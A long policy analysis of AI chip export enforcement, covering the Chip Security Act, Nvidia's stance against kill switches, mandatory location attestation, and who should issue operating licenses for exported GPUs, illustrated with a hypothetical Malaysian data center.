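None of the duties that Rehman quotes from the March version would require a kill switch, because a mechanism can verify that a chip has been diverted without being able to shut the chip down. The longer-term assessment in the version the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would not require one either. It would have officials study the costs of possible mechanisms and recommend a set that would detect diversion and smuggling. When Eastland reported, it was not yet public whether the final text would forbid kill switches. An operating license goes well beyond what these provisions require.

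The Act would still change Nvidia's position, because Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence only as company policy, which it could relax once Congress lost interest. In May 2026, when the tool was still optional, the Heritage Foundation argued that what was missing was a mandatory, standardized requirement.

### The duty to ask who rents the chips

The remote-access rule that took effect in November 2026 gives suppliers the different job of finding out who will use the chips. A supplier needs an export license if it knows chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide computing power above the rule's threshold to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

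Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center has such customers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data center's own customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Even when a sale needs no license, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one.

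In the Malaysian case, the supplier would ask before shipping who was going to rent the 8,000 GPUs. If the company started renting 800 of them to a Chinese firm a year later, the company itself would need BIS's permission, even though the chips had not moved. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power when the rule took effect have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

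The rule is good evidence that the government can make suppliers responsible for learning about their customers. But the questions don't involve Nvidia's keys, so a server manufacturer can ask them just as well. The answers may also be false, and attestation cannot detect that.

The rule may face a legal challenge too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not apply to providing computing power as a service, and it had asked Congress for a law to cover remote access. Nvidia supports writing the requirements into law, which would remove the doubt. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing it. If so, BIS is limited by disagreement between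 agencies as well as by a shortage of staff.

### Chipmakers as license issuers

No prominent researcher, company or advocacy group appears to want chipmakers to decide which chips may run. FDD Action, CAIS Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation back a bill about detecting diversion. Petrie would rather have a regulator decide, and Nvidia opposes remote shut-offs altogether. One can still make a reasonable case for giving chipmakers this role.

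A separate license issuer would still have to trust Nvidia's firmware. If BIS issued the licenses, the Malaysian company would therefore depend on both BIS and Nvidia to keep its chips running, and a failure at either could stop them.

Reliability is probably the best argument, since public agencies sometimes close. The US government shutdown of late 2025 lasted 43 days. Under Petrie's week-long sample license, all 7,500 GPUs that had stayed in Malaysia would have stopped long before the shutdown ended unless the licensing staff kept working. Even a 36-day license would have run out. Nvidia has operated expiring software licenses for about a decade, and it would lose customers quickly if it let their licenses lapse by accident.

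Foreign buyers might also prefer to have their chips licensed by a supplier rather than a regulator. Nvidia could agree by contract to renew the license of any chip that passed attestation and stayed in its approved location, and to pay damages if it refused without cause. A government agency would be unlikely to offer a foreign company those terms. Buyers would still have to consider the risk that the US government could order Nvidia to break the contract.

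One weakness of the reliability argument is that a company anxious to avoid interrupting paying customers will also hesitate to interrupt one that has diverted 500 GPUs. BIS could remove that discretion by publishing the conditions for renewing a chip's license, requiring Nvidia to refuse any chip that failed them, and hearing appeals from customers. Nvidia would still run the servers and keep them online during a government shutdown.

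That version seems defensible, but the government would decide which chips qualified, so Nvidia would no longer be the license issuer in any important sense. This version is close to what Petrie already accepts. Limiting the chipmaker's discretion to make its role acceptable also gives up more of the original proposal, which was to let the chipmaker decide.

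## Why Nvidia rejects kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia has said that it does not want the power to shut down its customers' chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, explained why in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement Nvidia published in August 2025. Earlier that year, Foster had told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting. Shortly before the statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chips it sold there. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* presents the statement as a reply to both. Rejecting all such controls suited both audiences, but it blurred some distinctions that matter for export enforcement.

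### One flaw in every chip

Reber mainly argues that a built-in control is a vulnerability, whatever its purpose. If a regulator can stop a GPU remotely, so can anyone who steals the regulator's key or finds a mistake in the mechanism. Engineers usually protect important systems with several independent safeguards, so that no single failure is catastrophic. With a kill switch, one stolen key could stop every chip that has the switch. Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018 that companies and governments hurried to fix. He thinks the law is right to make companies remove such weaknesses, and that it would be perverse to start adding them.

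He lists uses of Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines. The draft Chip Security Act, then before Congress, probably wouldn't have covered most of these. According to CSIS, it excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data on the spot rather than in a data center. But hospitals and airports also rent computing power, so suddenly shutting down 8,000 GPUs in Malaysia could still do a lot of damage.

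The argument is strongest against a shut-off command, because a thief with the right key could send it to every connected chip in an afternoon. It is weaker against an operating license. A thief with the license issuer's key could keep diverted chips running but could not easily stop other people's chips, because a chip reads only the licenses its owner gives it. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block the issuer until licenses ran out. Suppose the 8,000 Malaysian GPUs had week-long licenses that expired on different days, and each chip renewed at the last moment. Blocking the issuer for a day would stop about 1,100 of them, or none if the chips renewed two days early instead.

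Nvidia's firmware signing key is already a single point of failure of the kind Reber describes. Anyone who stole it could sign firmware that stops chips from computing, and chips that trust the key would accept that firmware, although the thief would still have to get it installed. Nvidia presumably accepts this risk because it needs updates to fix its firmware. So the company does sometimes think a central secret is worth having. Reber's heading says that hard-coded, single-point controls are "always" a bad idea, but his argument shows only that they are dangerous, and a government might decide that a particular control is worth the danger.

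### How far the Clipper comparison holds

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993. The US National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen in with legal authorization. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy split between two agencies. For every call, the chip created a temporary key to encrypt the conversation, then sent that key with the call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with a court order could collect both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the temporary key and listen. Storing copies of secret keys with a third party is called key escrow.

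Reber writes that researchers found flaws through which malicious parties could tamper with the system. The best-known flaw helped users get around the government's access. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that the receiving chip tested the block of data with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. A caller's equipment could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Investigators could not unlock the resulting encrypted conversation.

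That suggests a determined user may defeat a lock, much as a smuggler might forge a chip's reply or its license. It gives less support to the lesson Reber draws, that hackers would take over the lock and turn it against the owner. No theft of the escrowed keys ever became public, but few people used the chip, so thieves had little reason to try.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison altogether. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives three differences between Clipper and location checks that time a chip's replies:

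- The checks need only a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware.
- The checks cannot read anyone's data.
- Companies would run the checks openly, while Clipper was a classified program with secret algorithms.

The second difference matters most. Clipper was meant to expose the content of private calls, whereas a timing check reveals only a chip's approximate location. Attestation also requires no key escrow, because a verifier needs only each chip's public key.

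The hardware difference matters less than CAIS Action Fund suggests. Petrie's operating license would run in firmware, so a chipmaker could also use an update to add a control that stops chips. Clipper's encryption method was classified, but the government's access was public from the day Clipper was announced. Reber still says Clipper shows what is wrong with backdoors, which makes it harder to argue that he would accept an operating license as long as buyers knew about it.

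The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest on trust. CAIS Action Fund itself says that the government abandoned Clipper amid a fierce backlash. Foreign buyers might likewise avoid American AI chips that the US government could disable. The effect might be smaller at first, because these buyers have fewer alternatives than people who wanted private telephone calls in the 1990s. But the risk of a shutdown would give them a reason to invest in Chinese chips.

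### Objections to mandatory tracking

Reber's statement does not mention location verification. Reuters nevertheless presented it as Nvidia urging Washington against location verification, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Semafor. In March 2026, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected more directly. He said the association could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). He also called the proposed features costly and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

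CAIS Action Fund answers the feasibility objection by quoting Nvidia's own statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". It adds that prototypes already work on H100s. It also complains that trade groups oppose deploying the technology, then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. The complaint is fair, but prototypes tested on machines whose owners cooperate do not show how well the method would work against owners trying to defeat it. Both sides would learn more from a trial at a few dozen foreign data centers.

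Neuffer's phrase "on-chip mechanisms" also describes the bill less accurately now, because the March version accepts site audits as well. Trade associations had said that data centers with no internet connection could not comply, but CAIS Action Fund points to site audits as an option for them.

Neither side has good evidence about how tracking would affect customers' trust. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reported that industry executives still said in November 2026 that mandatory tracking would chill exports. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, quoting NBC News, reported that six companies that track sensitive shipments had argued in June that the bill would make American chipmakers more competitive. The chipmakers want to avoid a cost, and the tracking companies could gain business. The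 best evidence may come if some of Nvidia's neocloud customers switch suppliers rather than install Fleet Intelligence.

Supporters of the bill say they agree with Nvidia on kill switches. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area.) This clause rebuts the claim that the bill mandates a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund also says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the quoted clause only rules out a requirement, which may still leave an agency or a company free to adopt them. Another clause may go further, since CSIS read the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

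Some critics worry more about what might come later. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* noted that some policy experts feared a tracking requirement could lead to more intrusive controls. CSIS wrote that the draft left measures such as slowing chips down for a later study. Infobae reported that Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, has since said he will propose a stricter bill next year requiring operating licenses for advanced chips. His plan makes the critics' worry reasonable, though it doesn't make the present bill a kill switch.

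### Five cases

Reber applies several tests to chip controls without ranking them. He objects to controls that can disable a GPU, to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", and to anything in hardware that the user cannot change. He approves of "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as those for finding or erasing a lost phone. Many controls proposed for export enforcement fail one of these tests but pass another.

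| Control | Could it stop the chip? | Could the owner refuse it? | Reber's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in attestation | No | Yes | Permits it |
| Attestation required by a sales contract | No | Only by giving up the purchase | Silent |
| Disclosed license that expires | Yes, when it runs out | Only by giving up the purchase | Condemns it by implication |
| Remote shut-off command held by someone else | Yes, at once | Usually not | Condemns it |
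| Secret access path | Perhaps | No, because the owner does not know of it | Condemns it |

It is hardest to say whether Nvidia's objections cover contractual attestation. The Malaysian company would know about the software, which could not stop any of the 8,000 GPUs, so Reber's warnings about kill switches do not apply. But if the company must keep the software running to go on buying chips, the software is no longer optional in the ordinary sense. A check that a data center could turn off at will would do little against smuggling. Supporters of tracking sometimes ignore whether the software is optional. CAIS Action Fund quotes Reber on software features that the user controls, but starts the quotation after the word "optional".

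Reber would probably reject the expiring license, although his opening complaint doesn't apply to it. That complaint is about controls that operate without the user's knowledge and consent, and a buyer who signs a contract describing the license knows about it and has agreed to it. But he later compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that the customer should not drive. An issuer that can decline to renew the licenses of 500 GPUs has the same kind of power over the buyer. His use of Clipper also suggests that he would reject the license.

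Nvidia's past products don't fit that reading well, because its virtual-GPU license and its limit on cryptocurrency mining both restricted what owners could do with hardware they had paid for. Nvidia could fairly reply that the license covers only one feature and that nobody could trigger the mining limit remotely. Still, the company seems to object mainly to restrictions that cover the whole chip or serve a government's purposes, and less to those that protect its own pricing.

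Reber accepts remote wiping on phones, so he would accept a shut-off command that only the chips' owner could use. Such a command could help if thieves stole 500 GPUs from an honest data center, but an owner who sold the GPUs to a smuggler would have no reason to send it.

Reber writes that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", and supporters of the Chip Security Act agree. But buyers have difficulty checking that a chip doesn't have one. Reber recommends independent validation, but outside researchers have had to piece together how even Nvidia's confidential computing works, so for now a foreign buyer mostly has to rely on his assurance.

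### From an optional tool to a required one

Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said they could comply with the Act's anti-smuggling measures, Infobae reported. He recalled them saying something like "yes, of course we can do it", but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed his account.

Former congressional staffers gave Semafor a nearly opposite account, in which Nvidia said in 2025 that the tracking provision could not be implemented. In that account, which Freedom Bunker repeats, the company said tracking would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool. Its lobbyists also warned that tracking would open security holes.

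Both accounts could be accurate. The Act accepts site inspections, so a company could be confident that it can comply while doubting that anyone can track chips securely. Nvidia's representatives may also have told different offices different things, as one former staffer suggested. There is nothing in writing and Semafor's sources are unnamed, so neither account is strong evidence on its own.

In December 2025, four months after Reber's statement, Nvidia introduced location verification for its Blackwell chips as an optional software update, according to XTB's *A New Era for Nvidia’s Chips* (2025). Freedom Bunker wrote that Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature privately for months. The company still played down diversion, the problem that the feature could address. In a statement to MIT Technology Review in early October 2026, it called diversion insignificant, "a drop in the ocean"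 beside the computing capacity China already had.

On November 30, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* called the announcement a major policy shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light export controls. The announcement followed a scandal over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for possible chip diversion. Transformer reported that in 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", and presented Fleet Intelligence as part of the answer, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

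The requirement does not contradict Reber's central claim in the 2025 statement, that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors, because the monitoring program is read-only. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* set the announcement beside Nvidia's remark that it does not install "secret tracking devices". The two do not conflict, because customers know about the tool. Nvidia's announcement also kept some of the language of user control, describing Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

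But Reber trusted such software because users could choose whether to use it, and foreign neoclouds no longer have that choice. How far Nvidia has moved from that position depends partly on details it has not published. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method of checking location. Buyers can weigh the requirement before they sign if it covers only new purchases. If it also covers GPUs that neoclouds already own, Nvidia will be adding a condition after the sale, and customers will accept it mainly because they need more chips.

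The requirement is much harder to reconcile with the lobbying the former staffers describe. Nvidia should explain how it had a version of location tracking ready by December if the technology was infeasible in 2025, and why foreign neoclouds must accept it if it creates security holes. The company may have good answers. For instance, it can patch or withdraw its own tool faster than Congress can amend a law. Fleet Intelligence may also be too easy to fool to meet a strict legal standard, though that would make it a weak defense against smuggling.

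The timing suggests that Nvidia may have hoped its announcement would make a legal requirement seem less necessary. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, said the announcement could address some lawmakers' concerns. If so, it did not work for long. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that Senator Tim Scott cleared the Act for the defense bill three days later, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

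### What Nvidia could credibly administer

Nvidia could credibly run attestation and report missing chips, because it has never condemned either. Its opposition to kill switches might even help by reassuring foreign data centers that it does not want to disable the GPUs it monitors. But that reassurance is less convincing now that an opt-in tool has become compulsory in under a year. Nvidia could restore some confidence by promising in its contracts that the tool will stay read-only, and by notifying customers before the tool collects anything new.

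Nvidia could also refuse to sell more chips to a customer that cannot account for 500 of those it already bought. In Reber's analogy, this is like a dealer refusing to sell a second car to someone who lied about the first, which gives the dealer no control over anyone's brakes. The 2025 statement leaves Nvidia free to do this, but it is unclear whether Nvidia would give up the revenue.

Nvidia would be a poor choice to issue operating licenses. Each time it refused one, customers could quote its own warning about mechanisms beyond the user's control. Nvidia also regards a lock on its chips as a flaw, so it would have little reason to make the lock strong. If a law required licenses, Nvidia could tell buyers that it had no choice, but it would be carrying out a policy it had called harmful to American security.

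Choosing another issuer would not fully solve the problem, because Nvidia would still have to sign the firmware that checks the licenses. A government that wanted operating licenses would therefore need Nvidia to build and maintain a control that the company has publicly promised never to include.

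## The case for giving the decision to someone other than the chipmaker

Most proposals to take licensing decisions away from Nvidia would still have it design the chips, certify their device keys and write the firmware, but another body would decide what counts as a violation and which chips get another license. There would be some reason for this split even if Nvidia were scrupulous, because the decisions affect foreign relations and other people's property.

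Nvidia's interest in sales is the most obvious reason to give the decision to someone else. O'Gara and colleagues expect government bodies to be better placed to pursue safety because commercial incentives influence them less. Their argument is about AI developers, which may release models too early to keep up with rivals, but it applies at least as well to a chipmaker deciding whether to cut off a buyer of 8,000 GPUs.

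A chipmaker could also be too strict, for its own benefit. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming cards for AI training, against its terms of service, and suggest that a company could use hardware monitoring to keep each product in its intended market. They count this as a reason for chipmakers to cooperate, but it is also a reason not to let a chipmaker write the conditions for a license that every chip must renew. Nvidia could use the license to protect the price differences between its products, or to punish a data center that had started buying from a competitor, and claim in either case that it was enforcing compliance.

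Licensing decisions may also come to cover more than smuggling. Petrie's 2024 paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes a firmware design that would let regulators withhold licenses if they discovered dangerous AI capabilities. People whom voters or courts can overrule should decide whether a capability is dangerous enough to justify stopping thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list safeguards they would want around such power, including public comment on new rules, judicial review, advisory boards and public reporting. Against Nvidia, customers have only the rights in their contracts and ordinary commercial law.

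BIS does not offer all of these safeguards either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual requirement for public comment and from most court review. A law that made BIS the license issuer would need to add a proper appeal. Otherwise, a Malaysian company wrongly refused a license might have a better remedy against Nvidia, for breach of contract, than against the US government.

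### Who would issue the licenses?

O'Gara and colleagues describe operating licenses as keys that a regulatory authority issues. They leave open how it should issue them, which they consider mainly a policy question, but suggest that engineers could design systems in which several parties provide licenses together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names two possible issuers, a national regulator or a treaty body, which would set computation quotas and issue time-limited licenses to operators. Under a quota, the issuer would decide whether the 500 silent GPUs may run and also how much the other 7,500 may compute, though export enforcement doesn't need the second power.

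The most detailed proposals for sharing the decision come from a series of reports that the British research funder ARIA commissioned on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor". All the chip's traffic would pass through this processor, which could report on the chip's work or block it, and the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys if someone tampered with it. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues think it would be difficult to find an organization that all the major powers trust, and they hope a device could act as a trusted third party instead.

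Somebody would still have to set the device's rules. Petrie and colleagues say this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. For operating licenses, they consider requiring a signature from one government, any one of several, a majority, or all of them. They warn that physical security and checking methods could take several years to develop, so flexHEGs are not an option for the GPUs now in Malaysia.

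Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider giving the decision to the government of the country where the chip is used. In the Malaysian case, the authorities could send police to the building the same day, though the US government might doubt that they would act against a large investor. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a government could abuse this power over individual users.

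Petrie and colleagues also describe a "missing chips problem" that resembles the 500 silent GPUs, except that the suspect is a government. A state that had agreed to limits on AI could hide chips and claim to have lost them. If everyone could see that nobody was licensing the lost chips, the state could rebuild some confidence. But they point out that proving no license was issued is much harder than proving one exists, which only requires producing the license.

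*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, suggests having a few known chips on the monitored country's own side approve all of its licenses. The outside verifier would watch every message to and from those chips, so it would see each license, but it could not veto any. In the Malaysian case, BIS would know if the company licensed the 500 silent GPUs, and if the company did not, BIS would have good evidence that they had stopped. BIS would give up the power to stop a dishonest owner's chips, but the arrangement may be the most that a country wary of American control would accept.

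A chip's designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates. Baker and colleagues also think that if the parties distrust the designer, they would need a secure way to revoke its keys. This would limit Nvidia's power only if someone other than Nvidia could revoke them.

An international body could start with inspections instead of licenses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe international inspectors who would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to check that the chips stay there. Inspectors could start as soon as governments agreed to give access, whereas remote checks probably need better protection against tampering first. Inspections would at least give an independent body some evidence of its own before anyone trusted it to stop chips from running.

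### Foster's bill and the H200 rule

In the United States, Representative Foster's plan is the closest to legislation. The bill he says he will propose next year would require advanced chips to verify a license before connecting. He has not introduced a text, so it is not yet publicly known who would issue the licenses. His 2025 plan would have directed regulators to write the rules, which suggests a government issuer, most likely BIS, since it already decides who may receive the chips. But regulators could also write rules under which Nvidia would run the license server and make the first decision. The bill should specify who issues licenses and who hears appeals.

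BIS already requires outside testing before it approves exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. In January 2026, it opened sales of the H200, a data-center GPU one step up from the H100, to case-by-case approval. One condition was that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips to confirm their technical capabilities. BIS can therefore decide without relying on Nvidia's word about their performance.

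The precedent is useful but narrow, because the laboratory has the chip before shipment and needs no cooperation from the buyer, and its test can't establish where the chip will be six months later. A closer equivalent for operating licenses would be for a laboratory to test each firmware version before release, to confirm that a chip without a license stops working. Such a test might have caught a mistake like the driver that undid Nvidia's mining limit in 2021.

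### Three signatures out of five

Several bodies can share the power to issue licenses so that none can issue one alone. Suppose BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry, a Japanese agency, an EU agency and Nvidia each have a private key, and every chip stores the five matching public keys. The chip accepts a license only if the license has valid signatures from at least three of the five bodies.

Cryptographers can get the same result with a threshold signature. They split one private key into five shares so that any three holders can jointly produce a signature without assembling the whole key. The chip stores one public key and checks one signature. The Clipper chip's divided keys were a cruder version of this scheme.

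If a license needs signatures from three of five members, any three can issue one over the objections of the other two. Any three can also block one by refusing to sign, because the remaining two are not enough. To stop the 500 GPUs, BIS would have to persuade two other members to refuse as well. Nvidia and Malaysia would need one more signature to keep the customer running. A thief would have to steal three keys to forge a license.

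If a chip needs *k* out of *n* signatures to run, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals will stop it. Requiring more signatures makes a chip easier to stop and harder to keep running.

| Signatures required | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop it | If one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Any member | Only all five together | Any of the other four can still license |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three | Three of the other four must sign, so any two can block |
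| Five of five | Only all five together | Any member | Every chip stops when its license runs out |

If Japan left the group of five, the chips would still require three signatures. If a second member left, the remaining three would have to agree every time. If a third left, nobody could license anything, and all 8,000 GPUs would stop, including the 7,500 that had never moved. A member that left but kept its key could also keep signing licenses. To prevent this, the others would have to remove its public key from every chip, which would probably require a firmware update signed by Nvidia.

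Aarne and Petrie work through similar problems for the rules that a flexHEG enforces. Their basic design requires every major state or bloc to approve new rules, because otherwise a majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The rules also expire, perhaps every three months, so that everyone has to install the latest version. Any approver could then shut down the world's chips by refusing to sign, so they would let fewer approvers, possibly just one, extend the existing rules.

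If one signature is enough to extend existing rules, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three it lets two members withhold their signatures to extract concessions from the third. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not produce two conflicting approvals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

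The group's membership rule also needs protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which different kinds of updates can require different approvers, and an update can change the conditions for accepting later ones. If three signatures were enough to change the membership, three members could remove the other two. A safer rule would require three signatures for an ordinary license and all five, or at least four, for a change of membership.

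The Malaysian data center alone would need about 416,000 seven-day licenses a year, too many for five governments and companies to discuss one by one. The members' servers would have to sign licenses automatically for chips that passed their checks, and officials would debate only the rest.

### The 500 GPUs under three arrangements

Suppose the 8,000 GPUs need seven-day licenses and 500 of them stop answering checks. The company then emails to ask for new licenses for the 500, saying it has moved them to a hall with no internet connection. This could well be true, since some customers do isolate their machines for security, but somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

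If Nvidia decides alone, it notices within a day that the GPUs have gone silent. It knows what the customer has ordered and what faults the customer has reported, and it can phone an engineer there. If it refuses the request at once, the GPUs stop within about eight days of going silent. If it accepts the explanation, it can keep renewing the licenses for as long as it likes, and perhaps nobody outside the two companies will learn that there was any doubt. If the GPUs turned up in Shenzhen a year later, Nvidia could say that the customer had lied, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Nvidia had made a serious effort to check.

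In the second arrangement, Nvidia still checks the chips and issues the licenses, but BIS writes the rules and audits the records. Suppose Nvidia may keep licensing a chip for at most 30 days after it goes silent, and BIS audits every three months. If Nvidia follows the rule, the last license runs out around day 37. If it doesn't, BIS may find out only at the audit, and the GPUs could run for 97 days. The audit would also miss anything Nvidia had avoided finding out, because BIS would see only what Nvidia had recorded. But it would at least show whether Nvidia had broken the rule or BIS had written a weak one.

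In the third, BIS runs its own verifier and makes its own licensing decisions, but still relies on Nvidia's certificates and firmware. BIS notices the silence as soon as Nvidia would, but it doesn't know the customer, so it sends an inspector, who takes two weeks to report. BIS can refuse licenses in the meantime, which stops the GPUs within about eight days, or renew them until the inspector reports, which gives a smuggler about three weeks.

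Refusing seems the better choice if inspections are that quick. If the company is honest, its 500 GPUs would sit idle for about a week. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, that would cost $168,000, a little over 1 percent of the GPUs' $12.5 million purchase price ($25,000 each). Interrupting a training run could cost more. If the inspection took three months, refusing would be much harder to justify.

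| Arrangement | Time until diverted GPUs stop | Information behind the decision | Who takes the blame for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia decides alone | About a week, or never | Attestations, orders, support history | Nvidia, if anyone finds out |
| Nvidia checks, BIS audits | About 37 days, or 97 if Nvidia breaks the rule | The same, but BIS sees only the records, and later | Nvidia for breaking the rule, or BIS for writing it badly |
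| BIS checks and decides | One to three weeks | Attestations, inspections, intelligence | BIS |

These times depend on the assumed deadlines. BIS could make the second arrangement nearly as fast as the third by cutting the 30 days to seven and auditing every week. Nvidia's information advantage is harder to remove, because the company learns things from its ordinary business that a regulator would have to ask for. The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which servers automatically renew licenses for chips that pass, and BIS decides disputed cases after Nvidia hands over its support history.

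The blame would also affect how strictly each party decides. An official who let smuggled GPUs run might have to explain it to Congress, but wrongly idling 500 GPUs would mostly bring complaints from a Malaysian company, so BIS would tend to refuse too often. A deadline for each decision and compensation for owners who turned out to be honest would counteract some of this.

### If the regulator is slow, captured or distrusted

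Critics of BIS can point to an August 2025 Reuters report that thousands of export license applications were stalled there. Delays to operating licenses would do more harm, because a data center would have to shut down, whereas an exporter only loses time. Automatic renewal would prevent most of these delays. For disputed cases, Congress could provide that a license renews if BIS misses its deadline, though smugglers would then benefit from every backlog.

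The flexHEG reports propose another protection, a set of "baseline" computations that a chip would always allow, even without a license. For example, a chip might keep working in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It could keep a hospital's software running if licensing failed, but a smuggler might sell the 500 GPUs in groups small enough to qualify. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a baseline would be technically very challenging, since nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections.

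The worry about capture, that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to answer. Nvidia lobbies the officials who would be judging its customers, and the government has its own interest in sales. In December 2025, President Trump said that the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. The case for a regulator relies on its independence from chip sales, which is weaker in an administration that earns money from exports. BIS could publish how many chips were silent, for how long, and what it decided about them, so that outsiders could notice if large customers got easier treatment. A group of five would also help, but in the earlier example Washington might influence two of the votes, its own and Nvidia's.

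The most difficult problem is distrust abroad. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to monitor and restrict AI chips could use that power for surveillance or to control legitimate activity. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips accept a license from any one of several major states, so that they would stop only if all of those states refused. This might reassure a rival state, but it doesn't work for export controls. China could license the 500 GPUs in Shenzhen itself if it were one of the states, and it would have little reason to trust the system if it were left out.

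Requiring three signatures out of five would let China take part without being able to license smuggled chips alone. But China would have to accept that three other members could disable chips it had bought legally. It might agree to that under a treaty that limited American chips in the same way, the kind Aarne and Petrie have in mind. It has no obvious reason to agree just to help enforce American export controls.

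Malaysia, by contrast, wants to keep importing the chips and is not the main target of the controls. If it had a vote on what happens to GPUs on its own territory, it might accept American licensing more readily than if BIS or Nvidia ran the system alone. Sharing the decision therefore looks more promising with the countries that chips pass through than with the country they are smuggled to.

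## Can anyone check the chips without the chipmaker's help?

Even if BIS or a group of governments made every licensing decision, it would still depend on Nvidia's technical access to its own chips. That access consists of at least five assets, some of which an outside body could obtain far more easily than others.

### Five assets

| Asset | What a checker needs it for | How far Nvidia could share it |
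|---|---|---|
| Register of device keys | Telling real GPUs from imitations, and knowing how many exist | Publishes the certificates already; could share the list of chips and buyers under contract |
| Reference values | Telling Nvidia's firmware from altered firmware | Publishes them already |
| Firmware signing key | Controlling what the chips run | Could duplicate it but shouldn't, so others have to trust Nvidia with it |
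| Design documents | Knowing what the chips and firmware can do | Under contract |
| Early knowledge of flaws | Knowing when a pass no longer means much | Under contract, but only for flaws Nvidia has found |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, explains that Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacturing, and that only one of the chip's security processors can read it. An outside verifier doesn't need a list of these keys, because Nvidia (2023) publishes the root and intermediate certificates used to authenticate each GPU's own certificate. BIS would need a register of every chip and its buyer to notice that a company had enrolled only 7,500 of its 8,000 GPUs, but such a register is more sensitive because Nvidia's competitors would also like to see it.

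Anyone can download the reference values. A worked example on the IETF's wiki uses a single command to fetch a set for a network card's firmware from Nvidia's server. The set contained five measurements, one of them undocumented for that card, and the wiki's contributors complained that the entries did not identify the product they applied to. Nvidia could fix those problems easily, but the reference values would still be only fingerprints of the firmware, which don't reveal what it does.

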